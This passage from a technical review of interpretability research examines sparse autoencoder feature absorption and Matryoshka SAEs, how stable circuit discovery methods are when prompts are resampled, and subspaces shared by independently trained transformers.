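Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect in synthetic data with four true features and an SAE of the same size. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When one occurred only in the presence of another, the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific one. This fits *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026), which finds that features are stable when turning one off leaves the range of the others unchanged. A general and a specific feature fail that condition because the specific one can't be active without the general one.

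In the Gemma SAEs, absorption was more common in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active features per token. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) studied 29 SAEs with 65,000 to 1 million features and found that features in larger dictionaries activated less reliably on texts similar to those that usually activate them. Absorption would produce this result, but it isn't the only possible cause.

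### Stitching two dictionaries together

Splitting and absorption rearrange information that a smaller dictionary already had. A larger dictionary can also have features for things that the smaller one missed. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, developed a way to tell these cases apart. They trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with dictionary sizes doubling from 768 to 98,304 features. Reconstruction error fell from 2.72 to 1.14, while the number of active features per token stayed between 35 and 44.

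SAE stitching inserts a feature from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measures how the reconstruction error changes. The error falls if the feature adds something the smaller SAE was missing, and rises if the smaller SAE already represented it, because the combined SAE then counts it twice.

Testing every combination would take too much computation, so Leask and colleagues used cosine similarity instead. A feature in the larger SAE is novel if its decoder direction has a similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller SAE. Otherwise it is a reconstruction feature, which repeats something already in the smaller SAE. They chose 0.7 because features below that value tended to reduce the error, while those above it tended to increase the error. For two Gemma SAEs, the corresponding value was 0.4, so the same cut-off doesn't apply to every model.

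Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE, 657 (43%) were novel compared with the smallest. Adding them all to the smallest SAE reduced its error by almost 10%. One novel feature responded to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterparts in the smaller SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3. The smaller SAE had evidently failed to capture something, since its error was 0.59 higher when this feature was active than at other times, compared with 0.29 higher for the larger SAE.

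The other 879 were reconstruction features. The smaller SAE has only 768 features, so at least 111 of the 879 must share their closest match with another feature, as we would expect from splitting. To insert reconstruction features without duplication, Leask and colleagues linked every pair above the cut-off and swapped each connected group together. The swaps nearly always reduced the number of active features. Their effect on the error is less clear, because the paper reports an average improvement in one place and a general worsening in another.

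Retraining alone could produce some novel features. To check this, Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of the same size and found that 94% of features had a match above 0.7, so retraining seems to account for only a small part of the 43%. The 94% match rate is much higher than the rate in Paulo and Belrose's study, which used a stricter matching rule and different models.

### Breaking large-dictionary features into parts

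Some features in the larger SAE matched several features in the smaller one. Splitting doesn't explain this, but these features could be combinations of the smaller SAE's features. For example, a small dictionary might have three features for colours and three for shapes, and represent a blue square with two of them. A larger dictionary could have nine features, one for each combination of colour and shape, and represent the blue square with one.

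To look for combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE, an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE. The meta-SAE rewrote each of the 49,152 directions of one GPT-2 SAE as a sum of about four directions from a dictionary of 2,304. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time.

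Many of these parts closely resembled the features of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 features. This supports the idea that features in large dictionaries often combine features from small ones. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the parts listed for the Einstein feature do not fully account for it. The result also describes the dictionary's geometry, and the model may not assemble the Einstein feature from those parts when it runs.

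Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size is likely to give a complete set of indivisible features. They recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

### Why changing the size doesn't give a filtration

Separately trained dictionaries don't nest as the stages of a filtration do. The SAE with 1,536 features contains directions similar to those in the SAE with 768, but none that are exactly the same. Zigzag persistence doesn't help, because the dictionaries have no exact overlap for it to use. How long a feature lasts across sizes therefore depends entirely on the rule used to match similar features.

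Whether a feature counts as new can depend on the cut-off. In the earlier calculation, the direction $(p+c)/\sqrt{2}$ has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with $p$, so the "short" feature would count as a continuation of "starts with S" at a cut-off of 0.7 but as new at 0.75.

Whether a feature counts as surviving also depends on which dictionaries we compare. Suppose a feature's direction turns by 40° each time the dictionary doubles. Consecutive dictionaries would then have matching features with a cosine similarity of 0.77, and the feature would seem to survive each doubling. After two doublings, though, the direction could be 80° from where it started, with a similarity of 0.17, and a direct comparison would find no match. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), which tests for features that persist across sizes, avoids this problem by matching the starting dictionary to each larger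 one separately.

In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) traced features across SAE sizes by their activations instead of their directions. They used a small language model trained on children's stories and SAEs with 30 to 10,000 features. They scored each feature against candidates in the next larger SAE by comparing the activations of both on the tokens where the candidate was active. They lowered the score if the candidate's strongest activation was relatively weak, and kept matches that scored above 0.6.

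In the SAE with 300 features, one feature responded to female words, including "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". The SAE with 1,000 features had a similar general feature that did not respond to "Lily" or "Sue", and a separate feature for each of those names. Whether the original feature counts as surviving depends on how many missing cases the matching rule allows.

The features' lines of descent also don't form a tree, unlike those of clusters in a filtration. Bricken and colleagues found that features could split and merge between one dictionary size and the next. They had set their cut-off partly to keep the diagram small enough to read. Bussmann and colleagues found features with several possible parents, and drew a tree by keeping only the closest parent of each.

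### Building the nesting into training

Bussmann and colleagues also developed the Matryoshka SAE, which makes the dictionaries nest by training them together. The smallest dictionary consists of the first $m_1$ features, the next consists of the first $m_2$, and so on. Each has to reconstruct the activation without help from later features. Apart from a term that revives inactive features, the loss is

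$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m \in M} \Big\| x - b - \sum_{i \le m} a_i(x)\, d_i \Big\|^2,$$

where $M$ is the set of dictionary sizes. For Gemma-2-2B, the sizes were 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536.

This discourages absorption. If an early "starts with S" feature stopped activating on "short", the small dictionaries without a "short" feature would reconstruct that word badly. The table compares the result with an ordinary BatchTopK SAE of the same size. Both average 40 active features per token.

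| | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate for first letters | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Features needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

Absorption fell by about 90%, while reconstruction worsened by two percentage points and training took about 50% longer. The reduction in absorption depends on giving the small dictionaries' losses enough weight. When Bussmann and colleagues weighted each loss by the number of features its dictionary added, the reconstructions harmed the model's predictions less, but absorption increased.

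Nesting also makes matching trivial, since the hundredth feature is the same feature in all five dictionaries. But it guarantees that once a feature appears, it remains in every larger dictionary, so a long lifetime is not evidence that the feature is reproducible. To test whether the early features are reproducible, a researcher could train several Matryoshka SAEs with different sizes or seeds and check whether similar features come early each time.

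Later tests mostly support Matryoshka SAEs. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) compared five types of SAE on synthetic data with known features. Matryoshka SAEs recovered those features best, even though their reconstruction was poor. The type with the best reconstruction recovered the features poorly. Google DeepMind used Matryoshka training in Gemma Scope 2, its tools for studying the Gemma 3 models.

The advantage is less clear outside language. Bussmann and colleagues found no clear benefit on models trained to play chess and Othello, where the true board features are known. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared SAE features from CLIP, a model that represents images and text, with concepts labelled by people. For Matryoshka SAEs, agreement peaked at only 256 features and then fell, while for TopK SAEs it was highest at large sizes. But on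 the language model Gemma, Matryoshka SAEs mostly improved or held steady as they grew from 4,000 to 65,000 features.

*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also cautions that the training doesn't fully remove the problems it targets. *C²R* (2026), which proposes a rival method, objects that no clear theory explains why nesting should help.

### Why a coarse feature disappears

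A broad feature that disappears from larger dictionaries might have been an artefact of a dictionary that was too small. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, show that when an SAE has fewer features than the data, it merges parts of correlated features to reduce its error, and that the merging gets worse as the dictionary shrinks. For example, a "doctor" feature might include part of the direction for "hospital" because the two often occur together. A larger dictionary could separate them, and the mixed feature would disappear without any loss of information.

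A broad feature can also be simply the cheapest description. *HiPACE* (2026) considers a family of $k$ related concepts that are active together, each differing from a shared direction by an amount $\alpha$. Using only the shared direction leaves an error of $\alpha^2 k$ but saves $k-1$ active features. If each active feature costs $\lambda$, the shared description is cheaper when

$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

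With three active concepts and $\alpha = 0.5$, the threshold is 0.375. A broad feature could therefore appear or vanish when a researcher adjusts the penalty, even if the model stays the same.

Alternatively, the broad feature might represent a real concept that the SAE has split up to reduce the number of active features. The "short" experiment is the best evidence for this, because the model used the general direction even where the general feature was inactive. However, the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that this intervention covers only one feature in one dictionary.

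The base64 features suggest that both levels can also be real. Their largely shared predictions support a general base64 concept, while the differences in how they treat digits support a finer distinction within it.

A Matryoshka SAE can't show by itself whether the model uses broad features, because its smallest dictionary must use them either way. Its low absorption rate for first letters is informative only because a separate classifier had already shown that the activations contain the first letter.

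Varying the sparsity while keeping the dictionary size fixed would give better evidence. If the sparsity penalty is breaking up a real concept, allowing more active features should restore the missing cases, whereas an artefact of limited dictionary space would not be expected to return. Absorption fell in the Gemma SAEs with more active features, but their first-letter features also activated on more wrong tokens, so some of the recovered cases may only reflect lower selectivity.

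A causal test would be more direct. For the female-words feature, a researcher could estimate a general direction from other female words and remove it from the model's activations on "Lily" and "Sue". If the model stopped using "she" for those characters but otherwise behaved normally, the general concept would be real, regardless of what any dictionary contained. If only the directions specific to each name mattered, the original feature was probably a summary of separate words. Repeating the test on many vanished features would show how often each explanation applies.

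## Circuits that reappear when the dataset is resampled

A circuit is meant to show which of a network's connections carry out a task. Researchers compute it from a sample of prompts, but a second sample of prompts for the same task often gives a different circuit. The network doesn't change between samples, so the differences must come from the prompts or the method.

### From prompts to a circuit

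The subgraphs that Gebhart and colleagues extracted ranked edges by the size of the signal they carry. Circuit discovery ranks them by how much the output changes when that signal changes. A standard test task is indirect object identification (IOI), and the usual procedure works like this:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt, such as "Then Anna and Tom went to the park. Tom gave a drink to", which it should continue with "Anna". Also run it on a corrupted prompt in which the second "Tom" becomes "Emma", so that nothing favours Anna over Tom.
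2. Run the clean prompt again, but give one edge the signal it carried on the corrupted prompt. Record how much this changes a chosen metric, here the model's score for "Anna" minus its score for "Tom". The change is the edge's effect on that prompt.
3. Do the same for every edge, and average each edge's effects over many prompts.
4. Keep the edges with the largest averages, ignoring sign, and drop any that are left unconnected.

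GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges by the usual count, so measuring them all exactly on 1,000 prompts would take more than 32 million runs. Edge attribution patching (EAP) approximates the scores for all edges with just two forward passes and one backward pass. It multiplies the change in an edge's signal by the gradient, the rate at which the metric changes with that signal. A more accurate version, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several inputs between the corrupted and clean inputs.

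### How the cut magnifies small differences

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, traced the instability through each of these steps. They first measured exact edge effects in GPT-2 small, one prompt at a time. The standard deviation of an edge's effect was typically about half its mean, while the standard deviation of the same edge's EAP scores was often larger than their mean.

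That spread matters most for edges near the cut. Suppose the last edge to make it into the circuit has a true average of 1.00 and the first to miss out has 0.95. If their errors are independent, a sample of prompts will put them in the wrong order this often:

| Standard deviation of an edge's effect | 100 prompts | 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| half its mean | 23% | 1% |
| equal to its mean | 36% | 13% |

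An edge with an average score of 3 would stay in the circuit in every case. We should therefore expect strong edges to reappear consistently while others come and go, with more edges changing when the scores are noisier or there are fewer prompts.

Méloux and colleagues describe the causal effect of a component as a "volatile random variable". That description seems too strong for the exact effects. If the standard deviation is half the mean, 1,000 prompts are enough to estimate the mean to within about 2%. Some of the variation may be real, because a connection can matter on some prompts and not on others. The extra variation in the EAP scores is harder to justify because it comes from the approximation.

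Researchers usually compare two circuits with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of edges they share by the number of distinct edges in the two circuits combined. Two circuits of 100 edges that share 60 have 140 distinct edges between them, so they score 60/140 = 0.43. This is well above chance, since two random sets of 100 edges from GPT-2 small would on average share about 0.3 of an edge and score less than 0.002.

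The index also penalises differences in size. A 60-edge circuit that lies entirely inside a 100-edge one scores only 0.60. *Circuit Condensation* (2026), which trains a model further so that fewer connections carry a behaviour, therefore also reports containment, the share of the smaller circuit that lies in the larger. Between random seeds, its IOI circuits had a median Jaccard index of 0.53 but a containment of 0.93, so they differed mostly in size.

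### New samples, new wording and new settings

Méloux and colleagues distinguish a circuit's variance, or how much it changes with a new sample of prompts, from its robustness, or how well it withstands a change in the method. They studied GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version on three tasks: IOI, subject–verb agreement and Greater-Than, in which the model must complete a span of years with a second year later than the first.

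They measured variance in three ways. First, they drew 100 new datasets from the original prompts by bootstrap resampling, as in the tests for loops. Second, they used fresh datasets from the same source. Third, they used paraphrased prompts. The table gives the average Jaccard index between pairs of EAP-IG circuits for the five combinations of model and task that have results for all three methods.

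| Model and task | Bootstrap | Fresh datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Llama, IOI | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Llama-Instruct, IOI | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Llama, Greater-Than | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Llama-Instruct, Greater-Than | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Average | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

The paper's headline averages are 0.56, 0.79 and 0.80. The first two include subject–verb agreement, a task for which the team made no paraphrases. They also include GPT-2's perfect score on that task, which means little because its circuit was a single edge.

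Méloux and colleagues conclude that individual edges vary with sampling noise, while the general mechanism holds up better when the prompts change. But a bootstrap is meant to imitate drawing fresh data. If the datasets were the same size, the first two columns should be roughly equal, and a gap as large as 0.39 versus 0.86 suggests that something else differed between the experiments.

The circuits' accuracy supports the same conclusion. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit alone gives a different answer from the full model. For Llama on IOI, it was 0.66 under the bootstrap and 0.15 with fresh datasets. A circuit that differs from the model on two thirds of prompts has not captured the behaviour, so its instability is little evidence of whether a good circuit would be stable. The lower bootstrap scores for Llama on IOI are therefore weak evidence that circuits become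 less stable in larger models.

GPT-2 on IOI is the most informative case, with an error of 0.11 and a Jaccard index of 0.67. The circuits found there have about 20 edges, and two 20-edge circuits with that index would share 16 of them. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. At an index of 0.8, two circuits of equal size share about 89% of their edges.

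Changing the method had a larger effect. For Llama-Instruct on Greater-Than, the team found seven circuits using different settings and compared six of them with the most typical one. The circuit from a version of EAP-IG that took the median over prompts instead of the sum, and replaced signals with corrupted rather than average ones, had an overlap score of 0.086. The two circuits had 10 and 28 edges and shared about three. Even if the larger had contained all of the smaller, the score would have been only 0.36.

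On IOI, circuits of five different sizes, from 3 to 12 edges, all had an error of 0.69. Because this error is so high, it seems more likely that none of them had much influence on the output than that many circuits perform the task equally well.

Méloux and colleagues also varied the corruption in GPT-2 small by adding random noise of different strengths to the input. The circuits changed with the strength of the noise, and their overlap varied most at a strength of about 0.2. Unlike sampling variance, this disagreement would not shrink with more prompts. Adding weak noise and adding strong noise are different tests of the network, and there is no reason why both should find the same circuit.

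The stable core appears even when the samples and settings vary together. Across 330 Greater-Than circuits made this way from GPT-2, only 464 of the 32,491 edges ever appeared. About half of those appeared in fewer than 10% of the circuits, while the most common edge, from a late layer to the output, appeared in 92%. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the Jaccard index could hide such a core because it counts every edge equally.

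Two other studies found higher stability in easier conditions. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, ran EAP-IG with three seeds on 12 combinations of model and task and got Jaccard indices of 0.80 to 0.92. It compared nodes, such as attention heads, so two circuits that connect the same nodes differently would still match. In *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026), which studied image models, the index rose steadily with the number of examples, as we would expect if much of the instability is sampling noise.

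### A score that follows the signal

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, tried to reduce this variance with a better score. Let the input move from corrupted to clean in $K$ steps, let $a^k$ be one component of an edge's signal after $k$ steps, and let $g^k$ be the gradient there. EAP-IG and their method, CEAP, compute

$$\text{EAP-IG} = (a^K - a^0)\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k, \qquad \text{CEAP} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k\,(a^{k+1} - a^k),$$

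and add up the components. EAP-IG gives every step equal weight. CEAP weights each gradient by how far the signal moves during that step.

In a simplified form of the paper's counterexample, two edges, A and B, contribute separately to the output, and the input moves in three steps.

| | Edge A | Edge B |
|---|---|---|
| Movement of the signal at each step | 0.33, 1, 0.33 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Gradient at each step | 1, 0, 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
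| True effect on the output | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| CEAP score | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| EAP-IG score | 1.11 | 1.00 |

Most of A's movement happens while A has no effect on the output. EAP-IG counts that movement anyway and ranks A above B. Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP always ranks edges correctly when the output is a sum of separate contributions, and that EAP-IG sometimes doesn't. The proof doesn't cover real networks, which mix contributions in more complicated ways.

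To measure stability, they drew four subsamples of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits in all six pairs. They repeated this for the same three tasks, over a range of circuit sizes, in GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL, Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B. CEAP's Jaccard index was consistently higher than EAP-IG's or about equal to it, though the paper shows the gain only in graphs and four subsamples are few.

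A method could score a perfect 1 by returning the same edges for every dataset, so Wu and colleagues also checked unfaithfulness, which is $|1 - q_C/q_M|$, where $q_M$ is the change in the metric between the corrupted and clean prompts for the full model and $q_C$ is the change for the circuit. CEAP's circuits reproduced the models' behaviour, but not consistently better than EAP-IG's. The theorem doesn't explain the gain in stability, because it concerns the ranking of edges on a given input, and a score can rank edges wrongly in the same way on every sample.

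### Different templates, different circuits

The prompts for these tasks come from templates with blanks for names or nouns. Wu and colleagues took 1,000 prompts for one task from several templates and found a circuit for each prompt separately. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the prompts fell into two groups of templates. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group and hardly at all between groups. They report that circuits also depended on the template in the other tasks and in Pythia-160M.

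Pooling such templates can make stable circuits look unstable. Suppose two templates rely on separate sets of 50 edges, and the method keeps 50 edges. Each edge has an effect of 1 on its own template's prompts and 0 on the other's. A sample with 52 prompts from the first template and 48 from the second gives average effects of 0.52 and 0.48, so the method returns the first template's circuit. If the next sample has more prompts from the second template, the method returns the second template's circuit. The Jaccard index between the two results is 0, although neither template's circuit has changed.

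This can't fully explain variance, because CEAP improved stability in tests that kept the templates separate. It also fits poorly with Méloux and colleagues' finding that paraphrasing changed circuits less than the bootstrap did. But the two findings may be compatible, since paraphrased datasets with similar mixes of templates would give similar averages.

Wu and colleagues draw a much larger conclusion, arguing that because a task can have countless templates, a complete circuit for it may be impossible to find, and steering a model through its circuit may fail on untested wordings. In one example, they evaluated a prompt with a circuit found on another prompt for the same task. The full model favoured the correct verb form by 0.12 in probability, and the prompt's own circuit favoured it by 0.07. The other prompt's circuit favoured the wrong form by 0.22.

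The two prompts in that example differ in the position of the noun that the next verb must agree with. One began "The senators like to watch television shows and", where that noun is many words back. The other had the form "The teachers the parents", where it is the last word. Only the first requires the model to carry information forward from an early position, so even a model with no redundant circuits might use different connections for the two prompts. Templates that keep the noun in the same place would be a fairer test of whether the model has redundant circuits.

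*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) offers a competing interpretation, in which varying the inputs produces circuits that differ in structure but are functionally interchangeable. If so, different edges would not be evidence of different mechanisms. The reversed-verb example shows that circuits aren't always interchangeable, but it covers only one pair of prompts.

Training a model to have few non-zero weights might force it to reuse one circuit. Wu and colleagues tested this on models that predict whether a string in Python code ends with a single or double quotation mark. As the number of non-zero weights fell from 14.8 million to 0.9 million, circuit overlap between templates rose only from 0.31 to 0.34, and overlap between unrelated tasks rose by about as much. Two ordinary models scored 0.37 and 0.38.

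### A guarantee against changes to the dataset

In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) accept that an existing circuit discovery method is unstable and keep only the components it chooses consistently. They delete each example from the dataset with probability $p$, run the method on what remains, and repeat this 1,000 times. A component enters the circuit if its inclusion rate is reliably above a threshold $\tau$, and stays out if its exclusion rate is. If neither rate is, they abstain, which also leaves the component out.

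The guarantee rests on a simple argument. Suppose somebody adds, removes or replaces $r$ examples. With probability $p^r$, the random deletion removes every example that the edits affected, and what remains is the same as if the edits had never happened. The edits can therefore change a component's inclusion probability by at most $1 - p^r$. A component that starts above $\tau$ stays above one half as long as $\tau - (1 - p^r) \ge 0.5$, or

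$$r \le \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p}.$$

For image classifiers, Anani and colleagues mostly used $p = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$, which gives $r = 1$. An inclusion probability of 0.95 is still at least 0.55 after one edit, but could fall to 0.31 after two.

Anani and colleagues prove that, under these edits, a majority of runs would still include each certified component. This is weaker than their claim that the certified circuit itself stays unchanged. If one edit lowers the share of runs that include a component from 0.96 to 0.56, the component keeps its majority but falls below the 0.95 threshold, so running the whole procedure on the edited dataset could leave it out. Components that were just below the threshold could also enter the circuit.

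For language tasks, they certified circuits in GPT-2 small against 8 to 59 edits, using datasets of 100 prompts. The largest edit counts come from deleting 99% of the prompts at random. Each run then has one prompt on average, and about 37% of runs have none. If the method returned no edges for an empty dataset, no edge could appear in more than 63% of runs, which is below the lowest threshold used, 0.85. The certificate therefore depends partly on how the software handles an empty dataset, and a method that returned a default set of edges in that case would look more stable than it is.

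### What certification does to accuracy

The certified circuits were smaller and often more accurate by the paper's measure. The main image experiment found circuits for 100 classes in ResNet-101, using 50 images per class, and then set every channel outside the circuit to zero. The table gives each method's best accuracy and the share of channels it kept at that accuracy.

| Test images | Full network | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit | Channels kept, ordinary | Channels kept, certified |
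|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% | 95% | 70% | 34% |
| OOD-CV, unusual poses and settings | 20% | 73% | 93% | 40% | 27% |
| ImageNet-A, photographs chosen to fool classifiers | 7% | 60% | 94% | 40% | 34% |

Part of the network recognises 94% of images when the whole network recognises 7%, but the team tested each class's circuit only on images of that class. A circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would score 100% on crocodiles. Removing channels that support other classes makes a circuit more likely to answer with its own class, so a high score may show bias towards that class instead of better recognition of it. A faithful circuit would also reproduce the network's mistakes. Testing each circuit on images of other classes would show how much of the gain is real.

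The GPT-2 results avoid this problem because the correct answer varies between prompts. Ordinary and certified circuits both reached 100% accuracy on new prompts of the usual kind. The certified circuits used fewer edges, with 13% of the total instead of 30% for IOI and 1% instead of 4% for Greater-Than. On a harder version of IOI with added distractions, the certified circuit scored 91%, the ordinary one 85% and the full model 79%.

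The threshold itself seems to help on the image tests. Anani and colleagues compared certified circuits with a majority vote over the same 1,000 runs, which kept every channel that appeared in more than half. The vote beat a single run, and the certified circuits beat the vote by a wide margin. Pictures of what the channels respond to suggest a reason. For digital watches, the certified channels responded to watch faces, while those on which the method abstained often responded to hands and wrists. On a vision transformer, though, the best accuracy with certification was within about two percentage points of the ordinary method's.

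Repeating the procedure 40 times with different random deletions gave circuits with an average overlap of 0.97. This shows that 1,000 deletions are enough for a stable vote, but all 40 repetitions used the same images. In a more relevant test, the team searched for circuits again on shifted versions of the image data. The certified circuits usually overlapped more with the originals than ordinary circuits did. The exception was ImageNet-O, a set of objects from outside ImageNet's standard categories, where both methods gave highly variable results.

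### Stable but wrong, correct but unstable

Using more data reduces sampling noise but not bias in the attribution method. One attention head in GPT-2 helps with IOI by detecting repeated names. According to *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026), it ranks 7th among all heads by its exact effect but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimates the effect by a factor of 4.4. A circuit limited to the top 20 heads by attribution patching would leave it out. If that error is typical of IOI prompts, a larger dataset will make the method leave the head out more consistently, which will raise the Jaccard index between circuits found on different resamples.

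Certification has the same weakness, because it certifies what the underlying method does. It can therefore certify the exclusion of a head that the method underrates on every subsample, or the inclusion of an edge that the method always overrates.

Redundancy can stop a faithful circuit from reappearing when the dataset is resampled. Suppose a network has two separate routes for the same information, and either is enough to give the right answer. A method that searches for one small circuit will pick whichever route scores slightly higher on the current prompts. Another sample can favor the other route, so the method may return a completely different circuit that is also faithful.

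*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that two sets of edges with little overlap can both preserve the model's accuracy if they make nearly the same contribution to the output and that contribution is approximately linear. The theorem doesn't show how often real networks contain such pairs. *CircuitKIT* gives one example on IOI, where the CD-T method found a circuit as faithful as the EAP circuits but with none of the attention heads that earlier researchers had identified by hand.

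Redundancy may also depend on the prompt. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of small groups of neurons in language models from three families. Alternative groups that could perform the same function were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low, and less common when it was high. Low overlap on difficult prompts would then be partly due to the model itself, and a better method would not remove that part.

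Méloux and colleagues found that the Jaccard indices in GPT-2 sometimes clustered around several values. This could be a sign of redundancy, with the method switching between a few distinct circuits, but they note that a handful of borderline edges could produce the same pattern. A more direct test for redundancy is to remove the circuit and search again, which should reveal a second circuit if one exists.

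*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) ran this test on circuits for distinguishing living from non-living things. In each of four models, it removed the smallest circuit that recovered at least 85% of the behaviour, then ran EAP-IG on the remaining edges. The best replacements recovered almost none of the behaviour. This is good evidence against a compact, fully separate backup in those models. It doesn't rule out redundancy spread over many weak edges, or two routes that share a few essential connections, since removing one route would then disable the other.

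## Subspaces shared by independently trained models

Units in networks trained from different seeds have no natural correspondence, so researchers have to match parts by which inputs activate them, what information they carry, or how removing them changes the output.

### Matching neurons

In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four image classifiers that differed only in their initial weights and all reached an accuracy of about 58.7%. For each unit in one network, they found the unit in the same layer of another network whose activations correlated best with its own. In the first layer, these best correlations ranged from nearly 1 down to about 0.3, so some units had an almost perfect counterpart while others had no close one.

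Requiring each unit in one network to pair with a different unit in the other made some matches much worse. Li and colleagues suggest that one network might use six units to represent faces where another uses five, which would leave one unit without a partner. They conclude that networks learn some of the same low-dimensional subspaces but not the same individual directions within them.

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, ran a similar comparison on five GPT-2 models with different seeds, using 100 million tokens of text. For each neuron, they found its highest correlation with any neuron in each of the other models, averaged these values, and subtracted a baseline from random mixtures of the other models' neurons. They counted a neuron as universal if the difference exceeded 0.5, a cut-off they acknowledge has no principled basis. In GPT-2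 medium, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) qualified. The share was similar in Pythia-160M and 4.2% in GPT-2 small. The models compared had the same architecture and training data, so less similar models would probably have fewer neurons in common.

The few universal neurons seem to matter. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that over 80% of them remain universal at later stages of training, and that removing them significantly raises the model's loss. But most of a model's neurons have no close counterpart in other models, even though the models behave alike. Either the models compute in different ways, or they compute in similar ways along directions that don't line up with neurons.

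### Extracting an algorithmic core

Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, tests the second possibility. An algorithmic core is a small subspace of a layer's activation space that a task depends on and that recurs across training runs. The extraction method looks for directions along which the activations vary and to which the output is sensitive:

1. Run the model on many inputs, record the layer's activations, and subtract their average. This gives a matrix $H$ with one row per input.
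2. For each input, compute how fast the chosen output scores change with each activation. Stack these gradients in a second matrix, $J$.
3. Compute the singular value decomposition $HJ^\top = U\Sigma V^\top$, which ranks combinations of the two by strength. Keep the first $r$ columns of $U$. The core is the subspace spanned by the columns of $H^\top U_r$.

Suppose a layer has three uncorrelated units:

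| Unit | Spread of its activation | Effect on the output per unit of activation | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The core is unit 2, the only one that carries a signal to the output. Principal component analysis (PCA) would pick unit 1 because it varies most, and the gradient alone would pick unit 3.

Two interventions then test the core, using the projection $P$ onto it. The core is sufficient if the model still performs the task when $Ph$, the part of the activation $h$ inside the core, replaces $h$. It is necessary if removing that part, which leaves $h - Ph$, reduces performance to about chance.

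Schiffman points out that these tests apply to the subspace as a whole. They don't show that every dimension of the core is needed, or that the rest of the layer carries no information about the task. A core can lie mostly along directions that later layers ignore. If unit 1 in the example always equalled ten times unit 2, the extracted direction would be mostly unit 1. It would still pass both tests, because keeping it preserves unit 2 and removing it removes unit 2.

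### Three networks and one Markov chain

In the simplest experiment, Schiffman trained three one-layer transformers from different seeds to predict sequences made up of four symbols. At each step, the sequence repeats the current symbol with probability 0.75 or moves on to the next with probability 0.25. The best possible accuracy is therefore 75%, and random guessing gives 25%.

Each network reached 74.8% accuracy. In each, the method found a core made up of three of the layer's 64 dimensions. Keeping only the core left accuracy at 74.8%, while removing it lowered accuracy to 24–26%. Removing three random dimensions had no effect.

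The cores lay in nearly perpendicular subspaces, at angles of 76° to 89°. This is not very surprising, because nothing in training pushes two networks to use the same coordinates. On a scale where identical subspaces score 1, the cores overlapped by about 0.03, while two random three-dimensional subspaces of a 64-dimensional space would overlap by 3/64, or about 0.05, on average.

Schiffman therefore compared the cores by canonical correlation analysis. With both networks run on the same inputs, this method finds the weighted sum of one core's coordinates that correlates best with a weighted sum of the other's. It then repeats the search for sums uncorrelated with those already found. The result doesn't depend on how either core is rotated or stretched. The first two correlations were 0.999, and the third was between 0.93 and 0.96.

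Only the third correlation is good evidence. In a control with 12 seeds, random three-dimensional subspaces scored 0.89 and 0.65 on the first two correlations, and subspaces from untrained networks scored 0.90 and 0.79. The cores averaged 0.95 on the third, compared with 0.16 for random subspaces and 0.45 for untrained networks.

### Equal eigenvalues in different directions

Schiffman also fitted a matrix $A$ that predicts the core's state at one position in the sequence from its state at the previous one, $z_{t+1} \approx A z_t$, and compared the matrices by their eigenvalues. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches or shrinks a direction that it doesn't turn. For example, consider a matrix and a copy rotated by 45°:

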